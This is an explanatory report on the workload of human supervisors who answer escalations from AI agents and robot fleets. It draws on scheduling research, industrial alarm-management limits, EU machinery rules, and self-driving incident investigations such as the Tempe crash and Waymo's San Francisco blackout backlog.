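In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as purchasing, and count interrupting someone as a drawback of asking. When an agent lacks a fact, such as the latest acceptable delivery date, it can search old records, ask the person in charge, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the fact. A robot arm could similarly take another picture, ask the supervisor, or pick a different parcel.

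The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model charges for each period in which a task is unfinished, each search, each notification sent to the person and each answer the person gives. The aim is to minimise the total. An agent can keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. If it has no other work to do and the person is unavailable, another search is worthwhile when

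chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period × expected periods of waiting) > cost of a search

One of the paper's examples assigns a penalty of 1 to an answer from the person, 1 to each period of delay and 0.1 to each search. The person is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods and a successful search avoids a total penalty of 3. There is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it, so the first search has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't there, and after five failures the chance of success is about 2%. Another search would then reduce the expected penalty by only about 0.07, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for searching.

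The agent waits longer to ask when the penalty for a notification is higher. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent asks immediately and searches while it waits. At 3 it asks after one failed search, and at 8 after three. A robot that puts a high penalty on interruptions should likewise try more alternatives before it asks.

An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. In another example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one extra unit of work, even under the best policy. A warehouse that lets arms keep picking while they wait might therefore do well to accept more requests, and how rarely robots ask is a poor measure of their performance.

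When agents share a person, answering one delays the others. Wang and colleagues calculate the added penalty for each pair of tasks and call it the pairwise price of shared attention. Suppose neither of two tasks can continue without an answer, and each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one and 1 for the other. The person answers the question with the higher penalty first. If the person is available half the time, the other task waits two extra periods on average, so the pairwise price is 2.

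An agent cannot work out its place in the queue from its own situation alone. Suppose task A is urgent but its agent will probably find the answer, while task B is less urgent and its agent probably won't. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for the third task.

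In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, a policy based on these prices cost 18% less on average than always asking about the most urgent task, and 31% less than asking in random order. Most of that reduction came from weighing searches against questions. Adding the prices for sharing reduced costs by about 1% in these small groups and 12% in simulations with 48 tasks. In a smaller trial with real AI agents, using the prices reduced costs by 11% on average when the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, but by little or nothing when the person was always available.

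In that trial, a script played the person's role and always returned the right answer. The model also assumes correct answers, so it leaves out complacency and the errors of a hurried supervisor. In the model, the person is no slower after hundreds of questions than after one. A group of 48 tasks resembles a surge in some ways, but no new tasks arrive while the person works through it.

### Which request to answer first

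When several requests are waiting, a supervisor can answer them in order of arrival, take the shortest first, or start with those where delay does the most harm. Mau and Dolan, in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, give an example in which two robots stop at once, one needing 10 minutes of help and the other 5. If the supervisor does the 10-minute job first, the robots are stopped for 10 and 15 minutes, or 25 in total. Doing the 5-minute job first reduces the total to 20.

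But the shortest request isn't always the most urgent. Suppose three requests arrive almost together. The first, about a parcel already set aside, takes 2 minutes to handle, and the warehouse loses no picks while it waits. The second is from a mobile robot blocking deliveries to two picking arms. It takes 3 minutes, and the warehouse loses 50 picks a minute. The third is from a stopped arm. It takes 1 minute, and the warehouse loses 25 picks a minute.

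| Order of service | Total time requests stay open | Picks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 13 minutes | 400 |
| Shortest first | 10 minutes | 325 |
| Greatest cost of delay per minute of handling | 11 minutes | 225 |

The last order follows Smith's rule, a 1956 scheduling result. It ranks problems by the cost of each minute's delay divided by the handling time, so a problem that is costly to delay can go ahead of a quicker one.

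Taking short requests first also makes long ones wait longer. In the earlier example with 14 robots, nine in ten escalations took 15 seconds and the rest took 165. Serving the short ones first would cut the mean wait from 114 seconds to about 61, but the long ones would wait about 166 seconds. The long requests may be the unusual cases that most need attention, such as a spill. A warehouse could limit how long any request waits before it moves to the front.

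Mau and Dolan also considered whether to interrupt a job when a shorter one arrives, assuming the interrupted job has to start over. Interrupting reduces total downtime only if the new job is shorter by more than twice the time between the two arrivals. If a 10-minute job has been under way for 2 minutes, the person should switch to a new 5-minute job but not to a 7-minute one. The rule needs accurate estimates of handling time, treats all jobs as equally important and assumes the person follows the list. It leaves out the effort of switching to the new job and back.

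Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, found in simulations that robots surveyed an area much faster with this rule than with first-come, first-served service. Mau also concludes that fan-out is a lower bound on the largest practical team, which appears to contradict the earlier finding that 21 robots is a ceiling. The two conclusions probably differ because they assume different goals. If arms stop at random, a team of 25 would keep about 19 running, compared with 17 for a team of 21, so adding arms still adds output. But each stopped arm would wait about 160 seconds instead of 95, and the supervisor would be busy 95% of the time, leaving her even less time to look for faults that no robot reports.

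An experiment with human operators gives some support for taking short jobs first. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared this order with showing operators one request at a time in order of arrival, and with showing them the whole queue. Shortest-first did not differ significantly from the best condition on any measure except the number of victims operators missed in a search, where order of arrival did best. A warehouse that changes its serving order should therefore check whether operators miss more problems, as well as whether waits get shorter.

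### When helping robots delays other work

Even when a scheduling rule orders the requests, people still have to handle them. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* simulates staff who help the robots and also carry deliveries themselves. Support work more than tripled when the number of robots rose from one to four. The share of deliveries that were late or incomplete rose from 6.6% with staff alone to about 7.4% with four robots. For urgent deliveries, it rose from 3.8% to more than 5%.

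The delays build up as follows:

1. A request arrives while all the staff are busy, so the dispatch software gives it to a robot.
2. The robot waits at the pickup point until a member of staff can load it.
3. It travels to its destination, where it waits again for someone to receive the delivery.
4. After carrying a specimen or instrument, it needs more staff help with cleaning before its next trip.

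Each support task joins the same queue as the staff's own deliveries. The software sends robots only when nobody is free, so the extra work arrives when staff are busiest. In the staffing plan without robots, staff were busy only 47% of the time on average, but spare time at other hours doesn't prevent the delays.

Support tasks also break up free time. A 2-minute task in the middle of a 20-minute gap leaves two 9-minute gaps, which may be too short for other work. A warehouse could lose time in the same way if floor staff had to leave their own jobs whenever a robot needed help.

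The increases in lateness are small and depend on assumed support times, which the researchers did not check against a working hospital. A later version of the simulation, which added travel to each pickup, showed no stable benefit from two robots. Elevator capacity had a much larger effect. In one scenario with staff working alone, doubling it cut late deliveries from 55% to 3%. If warehouse robots mostly wait for an elevator, changing when they ask for help will do little to reduce delays. The simulated staff worked eight-hour shifts without taking breaks or slowing down.

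### Two people and twelve robots

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets two people supervise twelve real robots by dividing the work between them. The robots practise laboratory tasks, such as moving test tubes between racks, to collect data for further training. The Teleoperator stays in one place and uses a virtual-reality headset to take control of struggling robots. The Floor Operator watches the robots in person, triggers takeovers with a portable keyboard and resets the equipment between attempts.

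Dividing the work this way saves the Teleoperator from walking between robots and switching to other jobs. It also reduces training, because only one of the two people has to learn to steer the robots well, which can take weeks or months. A warehouse could similarly have one person answer requests remotely while another clears jams.

Software can also trigger takeovers. It is trained on the moments when the Floor Operator pressed the key, with normal operation as examples of when not to intervene. This could help while the Floor Operator is busy with a reset, but the software may also learn to miss the faults that the Floor Operator misses.

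After training, the robots succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts, depending on the task, and completed 1.7 to 4.2 times as many tasks per hour as before. These figures measure how much the robots learned, not how well the two people kept up. Zhai and colleagues did not compare this arrangement with two people who each did both jobs, so the results don't show how much separating the roles helped.

A second person also doesn't double the capacity for takeovers, because only the Teleoperator performs them. If each takeover lasted a minute, the Teleoperator could keep up only if each of the twelve robots needed no more than one every 12 minutes on average. If all twelve needed one at once, the last would wait 11 minutes. That delay may be acceptable when collecting training data, but a warehouse arm stopped for 11 minutes would miss 275 picks.

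## Alarm limits for operators in industrial control rooms

In a refinery or power plant, one operator often runs a large part of the process from a single console. When a pressure, temperature or liquid level leaves its normal range, the control system sounds an alarm, and the operator has to decide what to do. Like a warehouse supervisor, the operator responds to machines throughout a long shift, sometimes of 12 hours, whereas most experiments on supervising robots lasted minutes. Engineers have counted control-room alarms for decades and have published limits on how many one person should receive.

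### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. An electrical storm had disturbed several parts of the plant that morning, and the operators spent about five hours trying to stabilize them. Meanwhile, flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons then escaped through a broken pipe and ignited.

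Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated. Its summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists several causes. The control system showed the valve as open when it was shut. The refinery had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. There were also too many alarms for the operators to respond effectively. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or about one every five seconds for each of them if shared equally.

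The operators did not realize that the vessel was filling and could not empty. The control system could not warn them about the shut valve because it registered the valve as open. An overview of the flows in and out might have revealed the problem, but the screens had none. A warehouse supervisor busy with requests from 13 arms could similarly overlook a fourteenth that wrongly reports every parcel as placed.

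### How many alarms are acceptable

HSE also commissioned a survey of alarm systems in the chemical and power industries. Bransby and Jenkinson (1997), in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries*, reported significant shortcomings at a number of the plants they visited. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, their full 1998 report showed that alarm problems like those at Milford Haven were widespread.

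The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), an industry body, drew heavily on that survey for its guide, EEMUA 191. It published the first edition in 1999 and the fourth, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reproduces the limits from the first edition. In normal operation, an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes is "very likely to be acceptable", between one and two is "manageable", and more than ten is "very likely to be unacceptable".

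EEMUA set a separate limit for the first ten minutes after a major upset, when alarms come fastest. Fewer than 10 alarms in that time should be manageable, but may be difficult if several need a complex response. Between 20 and 100 are hard to cope with. Above 100, operators are very likely to stop using the alarm system. At Milford Haven, each operator's share was about 125 alarms in ten minutes.

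The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) calls the overloaded condition an alarm flood, a term it takes from EEMUA and the American standard ISA-18.2. A flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example at more than ten in ten minutes. It ends only when the rate falls below five in ten minutes, so a brief dip below ten doesn't count as a recovery.

British regulators treat these limits as guidance. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the British edition of the international alarm standard, IEC 62682, as relevant good practice and EEMUA 191 as a related document. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states more generally that operators need time to carry out the right response before the situation gets worse. A warehouse could apply that test by comparing how long each kind of request can wait with how long it actually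 waits.

### Practice first, experiments later

The limits began as judgments about working plants. EEMUA published them before researchers checked whether people could meet them. Researchers ran those checks mainly because plant engineers doubted the limit for upsets.

In 2004, Reising and two other researchers analysed videos of operators handling upsets in a realistic training simulator and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds on average. They combined this estimate with earlier research suggesting that people should be busy for no more than 80% of the available time. The result is about one minute per alarm, or ten alarms in ten minutes, which matches EEMUA's limit. Under the more cautious 70% guideline, the limit would be eight or nine.

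This supports the limit for upsets but not the much lower one for normal operation. If each alarm takes 49 seconds, one every ten minutes would occupy an operator for 8% of the time, and two would occupy 16%. EEMUA probably had good reasons for a lower limit, since operators also adjust the process, talk to staff in the plant and investigate the causes of alarms. But the figure of one alarm per ten minutes doesn't seem to come from an experiment.

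EEMUA recommends the same alarm limits for every plant. Some of the companies in Reising and Montgomery's study objected that these limits don't account for a unit's size, complexity or level of automation.

### What plants measured

The HSE survey found an average of about five alarms per ten minutes, according to Reising and Montgomery. Their own study covered 37 consoles, mostly in North American refineries and chemical plants, and found an average of 2.3. About a third of the consoles stayed below one alarm per ten minutes, and roughly another quarter had between one and two.

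The average of 2.3 may be too high for normal operation, because the companies could not separate quiet periods from upsets. But it is probably lower than the industry average, because the companies acknowledged that they were more likely to have data for their better consoles.

None of the consoles stayed within EEMUA's limit for upsets throughout the months studied. The two best had some ten-minute periods with 11 to 20 alarms. The other 35 all had worse periods, and 24 had at least one with more than 100. The two best consoles may not have had a serious upset in that time.

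The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives higher counts. It compares EEMUA's target of 144 alarms a day with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Those averages equal between 8 and 14 alarms per ten minutes. Peak rates in the same comparison are 180 to 350 alarms per ten minutes, depending on the industry.

Some of the variation depends on what counts as an alarm. In 1997, according to Honeywell's *Synopsis* of a conference on alarm systems, the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England produced 730 alert alarms a day and another 5,970 that only gave information. That is about five alarms every ten minutes if only the alerts are counted, and about 47 if both types are. Anyone comparing supervisors at two warehouses would likewise need to know whether each warehouse counts every notification or only those that require an answer.

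Human Factors 101 also quotes an account of the Esso gas plant at Longford, Australia, where operators routinely faced 300 to 400 alarms a day. After one incident, investigators counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. Even the routine rate, between two and three every ten minutes, exceeded the range that EEMUA calls manageable.

SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, later reviewed how companies maintain their alarm systems and train the people who use them. It found there was still room for improvement.

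Plant size does not explain the alarm rates well. Reising and Montgomery looked for links between a console's alarm rate and the number of control valves, the number of alarms installed and a dozen other factors. No single factor predicted the rate closely, and the best combination accounted for little more than half of the variation. With so few consoles and so many factors, even that may exaggerate how predictable the rates were. A warehouse would therefore do better to count escalations than to estimate a supervisor's load from the number of robots alone.

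All these figures count the alarms that operators received, not how many they answered in time or correctly.

### From alarms to robots

If one escalation is equivalent to one alarm, EEMUA's limits for normal operation convert directly into fleet sizes:

| Average calls per ten minutes | EEMUA's rating | Robots per person at 1 escalation an hour each | Robots per person at 6 escalations an hour each |
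|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable below this rate | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | Manageable below this rate | 12 | 2 |
| 5 | Likely to be over-demanding above this rate | 30 | 5 |
| 10 | Very likely to be unacceptable above this rate | 60 | 10 |

The supervisor in the worked shift covers 14 robots and receives 84 escalations an hour, or 14 every ten minutes, which is far too many by this count. That is an alarm flood, and it would almost never end, because the rate would rarely fall below five every ten minutes. Yet at 30 seconds per escalation, she spends only 70% of her time answering them.

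Surges would make the supervisor's load harder to manage. If new packaging stopped all 14 arms at once while the usual requests kept arriving, she would receive about 28 requests in ten minutes, a number EEMUA rates as hard to cope with after an upset. Even if each robot normally escalated only once an hour, the total would be about 16, still above the limit of 10.

### One click or a long diagnosis

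An alarm and a picking question often take different amounts of work, although the direct conversion treats them as equal. Control-room operators typically accept an alarm and quickly judge whether they can ignore it, deal with it briefly or need to investigate. An investigation can take many minutes because the operator has to find the cause, correct it and then watch whether the correction works. A Plus One crew chief answers most requests in about 6 seconds by clicking on a picture.

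Comparing the time that alarms and escalations take, rather than their number, gives larger fleet sizes. EEMUA's upper limit for a manageable load is two alarms per ten minutes, which take 98 seconds at 49 seconds each. In that time, a supervisor could answer three escalations of 30 seconds or 16 of 6 seconds. If each robot escalates six times an hour, or once every ten minutes, the limit would therefore allow three or 16 robots, instead of the two in the table.

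Even these figures may be too low, because the 49 seconds come from upsets, when operators have no time to investigate each alarm fully. If an alarm in normal operation takes five minutes to resolve, one alarm every ten minutes keeps the operator busy half the time. A supervisor who spends 30 seconds on each escalation would be equally busy with ten robots. EEMUA's lowest limit could therefore correspond to one robot or ten, depending on how much work each alarm involves.

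Refinery alarms also differ from picking-arm requests in how often they share a cause. The parts of a refinery are connected by pipes, so one blocked valve can set off many different alarms as pressures and levels change elsewhere. The operator has to infer the common cause from the pattern. Requests from picking arms are mostly unrelated, and the picture sent with each one usually contains the information needed to answer it. Requests from stalled mobile robots are more like refinery alarms, because other robots may queue behind a stalled one, and the robot that sends the request may not be the one with the fault.

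Mistakes are also usually less serious in a warehouse. A wrong response in a refinery can cause an explosion, which justifies a wide safety margin, whereas if a warehouse supervisor clicks on the wrong parcel, the robot arm usually just tries again. But a supervisor who has other duties, as a plant operator does, needs a wider margin than one who only answers questions about pictures.

The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* explains why companies should not only count alarms but also assess whether the high-priority ones help operators understand the plant. A warehouse could similarly ask supervisors which requests gave them enough information to decide.

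Control-room methods are still useful for warehouses, even if the numerical limits don't apply there. Engineers count alarms in ten-minute periods and set separate limits for normal work and for upsets, so the average for a shift doesn't hide a surge. Plants also track the few alarms that go off most often, since fixing those can remove a large share of the load. Some also change alarm settings automatically to suit what the plant is doing.

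### European rules on supervising mobile robots

EU machinery law requires some supervision of mobile robots but does not limit how many one person may supervise. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for the design of machines sold in the EU. It requires autonomous mobile machinery to have, where relevant, a "supervisory function" that sends information to a person at a distance. The machine must not be able to operate while this function is inactive.

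This function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating and moving, and alert her to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require her to step in. The only remote actions she may take are stopping the machine, starting it, and moving it to a safe position and state. She may take them only when she can see the machine's movements and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working.

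The requirements for this function do not limit how many machines or alerts one supervisor can have. This is easier to understand given another rule, which requires the machine's own control system to perform the safety functions even when a supervisor gives it orders. A mobile robot should therefore avoid hitting a person whether or not its supervisor is paying attention. If she answers its requests late, the result is mostly lost work, which the regulation does not address.

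The requirement to see each machine could still limit a supervisor indirectly. A power cut like the San Francisco blackout that stalled self-driving cars might leave 30 mobile robots needing a restart. If the supervisor takes 20 seconds to check the area around each one, the last robot restarts after 10 minutes. A single button that restarted all 30 would comply with the requirement only if the supervisor could see all their working areas.

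The rule is less clear about other kinds of help. Choosing which box a mobile robot should pick is not among the permitted actions, so a manufacturer might have to provide a separate function for it. The requirements do not cover picking arms fixed to the floor, because those are not mobile machinery.

Manufacturers have to build in the supervisory function, but the warehouse decides how many robots to assign to each person. The regulation lets EU countries set their own requirements to protect workers who use machinery, as long as these don't require changes to a machine that conflict with EU rules. A country could therefore regulate staffing where safety depends on it. Firms that use mobile robots also need to check more specialised standards, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks and the American R15.08 for industrial mobile robots.

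## Accident investigations and operating records from self-driving cars

Self-driving taxi companies use remote staff much as Plus One uses crew chiefs. The cars do most of the driving alone. When a car's software has low confidence about something, it sends a question to a remote agent, who answers it and then takes the next question, which may come from a different car. Because the cars use public roads, crash investigators, regulators and city officials look into what happened when something goes wrong. Their reports are among the few public accounts of people answering escalations from a large robot fleet.

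Investigators look mainly at cases that went wrong, so these records show how human supervision can fail but not how often it does. In Tempe, Arizona, a safety driver did not notice a hazard. In Austin, Texas, a remote agent gave a wrong answer. In San Francisco, agents answered too slowly because too many cars needed them at once.

### Tempe: nobody was watching the road

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake.

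The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The driver was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on it.

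The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The board called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

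The NTSB also held Uber partly responsible. It found that the company had assessed safety risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively and lacked adequate measures against complacency. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber could have reviewed recordings of its drivers' behavior, but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of safety drivers in each test car from two to one, according to Fortune. The NTSB found that this change made the weak oversight worse.

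The driver had been on the road for about 19 minutes, long enough for detection to start falling in laboratory studies of vigilance. But the people in those studies were trying to watch the display, whereas she had chosen to do a second task.

The Tempe crash is therefore most relevant to one part of a warehouse supervisor's job, watching camera feeds for unreported faults. The driver was responsible for a single car and had no queue of requests, so the crash is weak evidence of how many robots one person can cover. But it does show that a company can have the means to check whether people are watching and not use them. A warehouse could regularly review how often supervisors open each camera feed, rather than checking only after an accident.

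Better software might also have prevented the death, even if the driver had been no more attentive. Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

### Austin: the car stopped and the agent answered "No"

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

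NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car's software asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved off, and nobody crashed.

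It was a clear day, so poor visibility is not an obvious explanation. The NTSB has established what the agent was asked, what they answered and the order of events, but not why they answered as they did. Its preliminary account, released in March 2026, does not give the agent's response time, describe the picture on their screen or say how many requests they had handled that morning, so whether workload played a part is unknown. A hurried agent could have made this mistake, but so could one who had been waiting for work and barely glanced at the picture.

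*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, also raises the possibility that the agent did not have a US driver's licence, or that a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. The report discusses licences mainly in relation to Waymo's overseas staff, but this agent was in Michigan. Waymo says that data typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and its US centres. The car had stopped for the bus before it sent the question, so a delay of that length seems unlikely to explain the answer, but the NTSB has not ruled it out.

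The case is also relevant to whether a robot can protect itself from a supervisor's mistake. Waymo told Markey in a February 2026 letter that its cars can reject an agent's advice and are designed to refuse unsafe paths. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on those assurances.

A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, such as a cyclist in the way. An answer to a factual question is harder to check, since the software requests one only when its own estimate is uncertain. For example, a picking arm might stop and send a supervisor the question of whether it is holding one parcel or two. If the supervisor wrongly answers "one", the arm may have no way to detect the error. A warehouse could send the question to a second person when the first answer contradicts the software's best estimate, but this would take more staff time and would not catch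 every error.

### What later investigations have added

The Austin incident was one of many. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo cars had received at least two dozen violations in the city by January 2026. Waymo pointed out that none had led to a collision and said it safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses each week.

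Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to address school bus incidents. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle defects in the United States, opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The inquiry is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

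A human agent gave a wrong answer in the 12 January incident, but in others the car may have passed a bus without asking anyone, so these incidents can't all be counted as human errors. The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, so it could finish in early 2027.

### San Francisco: a power cut and a backlog of questions

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But sometimes the software also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the answer.

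Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars first detected dark traffic signals at about noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation began to rise far above their usual number. Agents took longer to respond, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or sending them back to its depots more quickly.

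The dark signals affected hundreds of cars, just as new packaging might affect every robot arm in a warehouse. The surge in questions lasted longer than a single burst because a car that got an answer could soon reach another dark signal and ask again. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. With 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., that is roughly eight or nine crossings per car. Most crossings must have gone smoothly, but if even a small share led to questions, there could be many in a short time.

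Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and that they worked well in smaller outages. A rule that produces a manageable number of questions from a small fleet can overwhelm staff when the fleet grows. The same could happen in a warehouse that requires a supervisor to approve every restart after a power cut and then doubles its number of robots.

### Vehicles or stoppages?

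In its filing, Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages during the blackout, each lasting at least 120 seconds, in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Only 829 cars were in the area, so the average was about two stoppages per car, though some cars may have stopped several times and others not at all. Some accounts therefore overstate the number of cars involved, including one from SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, which reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled.

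The figure also doesn't show how many questions went unanswered for two minutes. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic or another driver's erratic behaviour. It also says that, without an expert review of each stop, it cannot always tell whether the car needed help.

More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. SFCTA puts manual retrievals at 63 or more, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic, so not every retrieval involved a blocked street.

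### A delayed ambulance and a second queue

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a disabled Waymo car that blocked an ambulance's way. A dispatcher had sent the ambulance to a location near Natoma and 7th Streets at 5:14 p.m. City staff first called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 p.m. to ask it to move the car, and called again at 5:55 p.m. to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.

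The hotline had become a second bottleneck. Between roughly 3 p.m. and 8 p.m., dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The backlog at Waymo therefore took up the time of emergency dispatchers outside the company, on a day when the city received about 40% more emergency calls than average.

The agency identified 42 separate incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 p.m. and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips, but people still had to deal with the cars that were already stuck.

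The agency believes its count is too low, because staff gave priority to emergencies over keeping records. It also acknowledges that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Even so, the ambulance case shows that an average response time can be misleading. Most cars eventually drove on by themselves, but one that did not was in the way of an ambulance. A warehouse that answers requests strictly in order of arrival could leave a mobile robot blocking a fire exit while a supervisor approves routine picks.

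### Too few people, or poor management of the queue?

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having difficulty.

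Waymo had begun sending some cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m., but only because of power cuts at its own facilities. By the time it suspended the service, requests had been well above normal for nearly an hour. In a warehouse, stopping some robots early would reduce output, but the supervisor would receive fewer new requests while clearing the backlog.

Shortly after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can also lengthen delays, beyond what a shortage of staff alone would explain. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might have to free one car before another could move. Software that treats each car as a separate case could assign agents to cars that are still blocked.

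Smith described this as speculation, and Waymo has not published enough about its queue to test it. Waymo's explanation, that a spike in requests created a backlog, is consistent with both a shortage of agents and poor sorting of requests. Adding staff would help with a shortage, but if agents are answering requests in the wrong order, Waymo may need to change how it assigns requests.

### Waymo's remedies

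Most of the changes that Waymo has described would reduce the number of questions or help it react sooner:

- An automatic alert now tells staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase.
- Waymo can mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of confirmation requests they send.
- The company has increased training for the people who answer its emergency hotline.
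- It has created a triage system to put operational problems in order of priority.

The alert could have helped on 20 December, when nearly an hour passed between the sharp rise in requests and the suspension of service. Marking the area as blacked out addresses the shared cause of the requests, so agents no longer have to confirm the same fact for each car. A similar step in a warehouse would be a single instruction that sends all of one supplier's cartons to a manual station.

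Reducing confirmation requests also gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Waymo says the cars will cross dark intersections "more decisively", which is an improvement if their judgment is usually right. Waymo reports in its filing that the cars handled the vast majority of situations correctly that day. But it does not report how often agents responded to a confirmation request by telling the car to wait, which would show how much protection the requests provided.

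At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to tell city officials when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. It also declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, or how many remote staff it had relative to the number of cars in operation.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo had already given company-wide staffing figures in February. *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, roughly three times the number of robots the supervisor covers in this report's example shift.

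An agent's workload depends on the request rate and handling time as well as the ratio. The following table shows the load on each agent for several assumed rates and times, with requests spread evenly among the agents.

| Requests per car per hour | Load at 10 seconds per request | Load at 30 seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 36% |
| 3 | 36% | 107% |
| 6 | 71% | 214% |

With 43 cars each, agents could be idle most of the time or fall further behind every minute. The calculation also assumes that every car is in service, which is unlikely. Counting trips avoids that assumption. Waymo provides more than 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 an hour for each agent on duty. If each trip led to one 30-second request, agents would be busy 28% of the time, but nobody outside the company knows whether one request per trip is realistic.

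In February 2026, Senator Markey wrote to seven companies that operate or test self-driving vehicles (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) to ask how often their remote staff provided assistance. All seven withheld the figure. Waymo said the information would help competitors. It also said that it tracks requests by city and time of day so that it has enough staff, and that improvements to its software have reduced the number of requests per mile.

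Waymo also argues that the number of requests would reveal little about how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. That is a reasonable objection to judging the software by that number. But an outsider estimating agents' workload would still need to know how many requests reach a person and how long that person spends on them, including requests that the car withdraws partway through.

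Waymo also matches each request with an agent certified for that type of task, and only a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and other emergencies. During a surge, requests could wait even while some of the 70 agents are free, because those agents aren't certified to answer them. A warehouse would face the same problem if only one of its supervisors knew how to restart the mobile robots.

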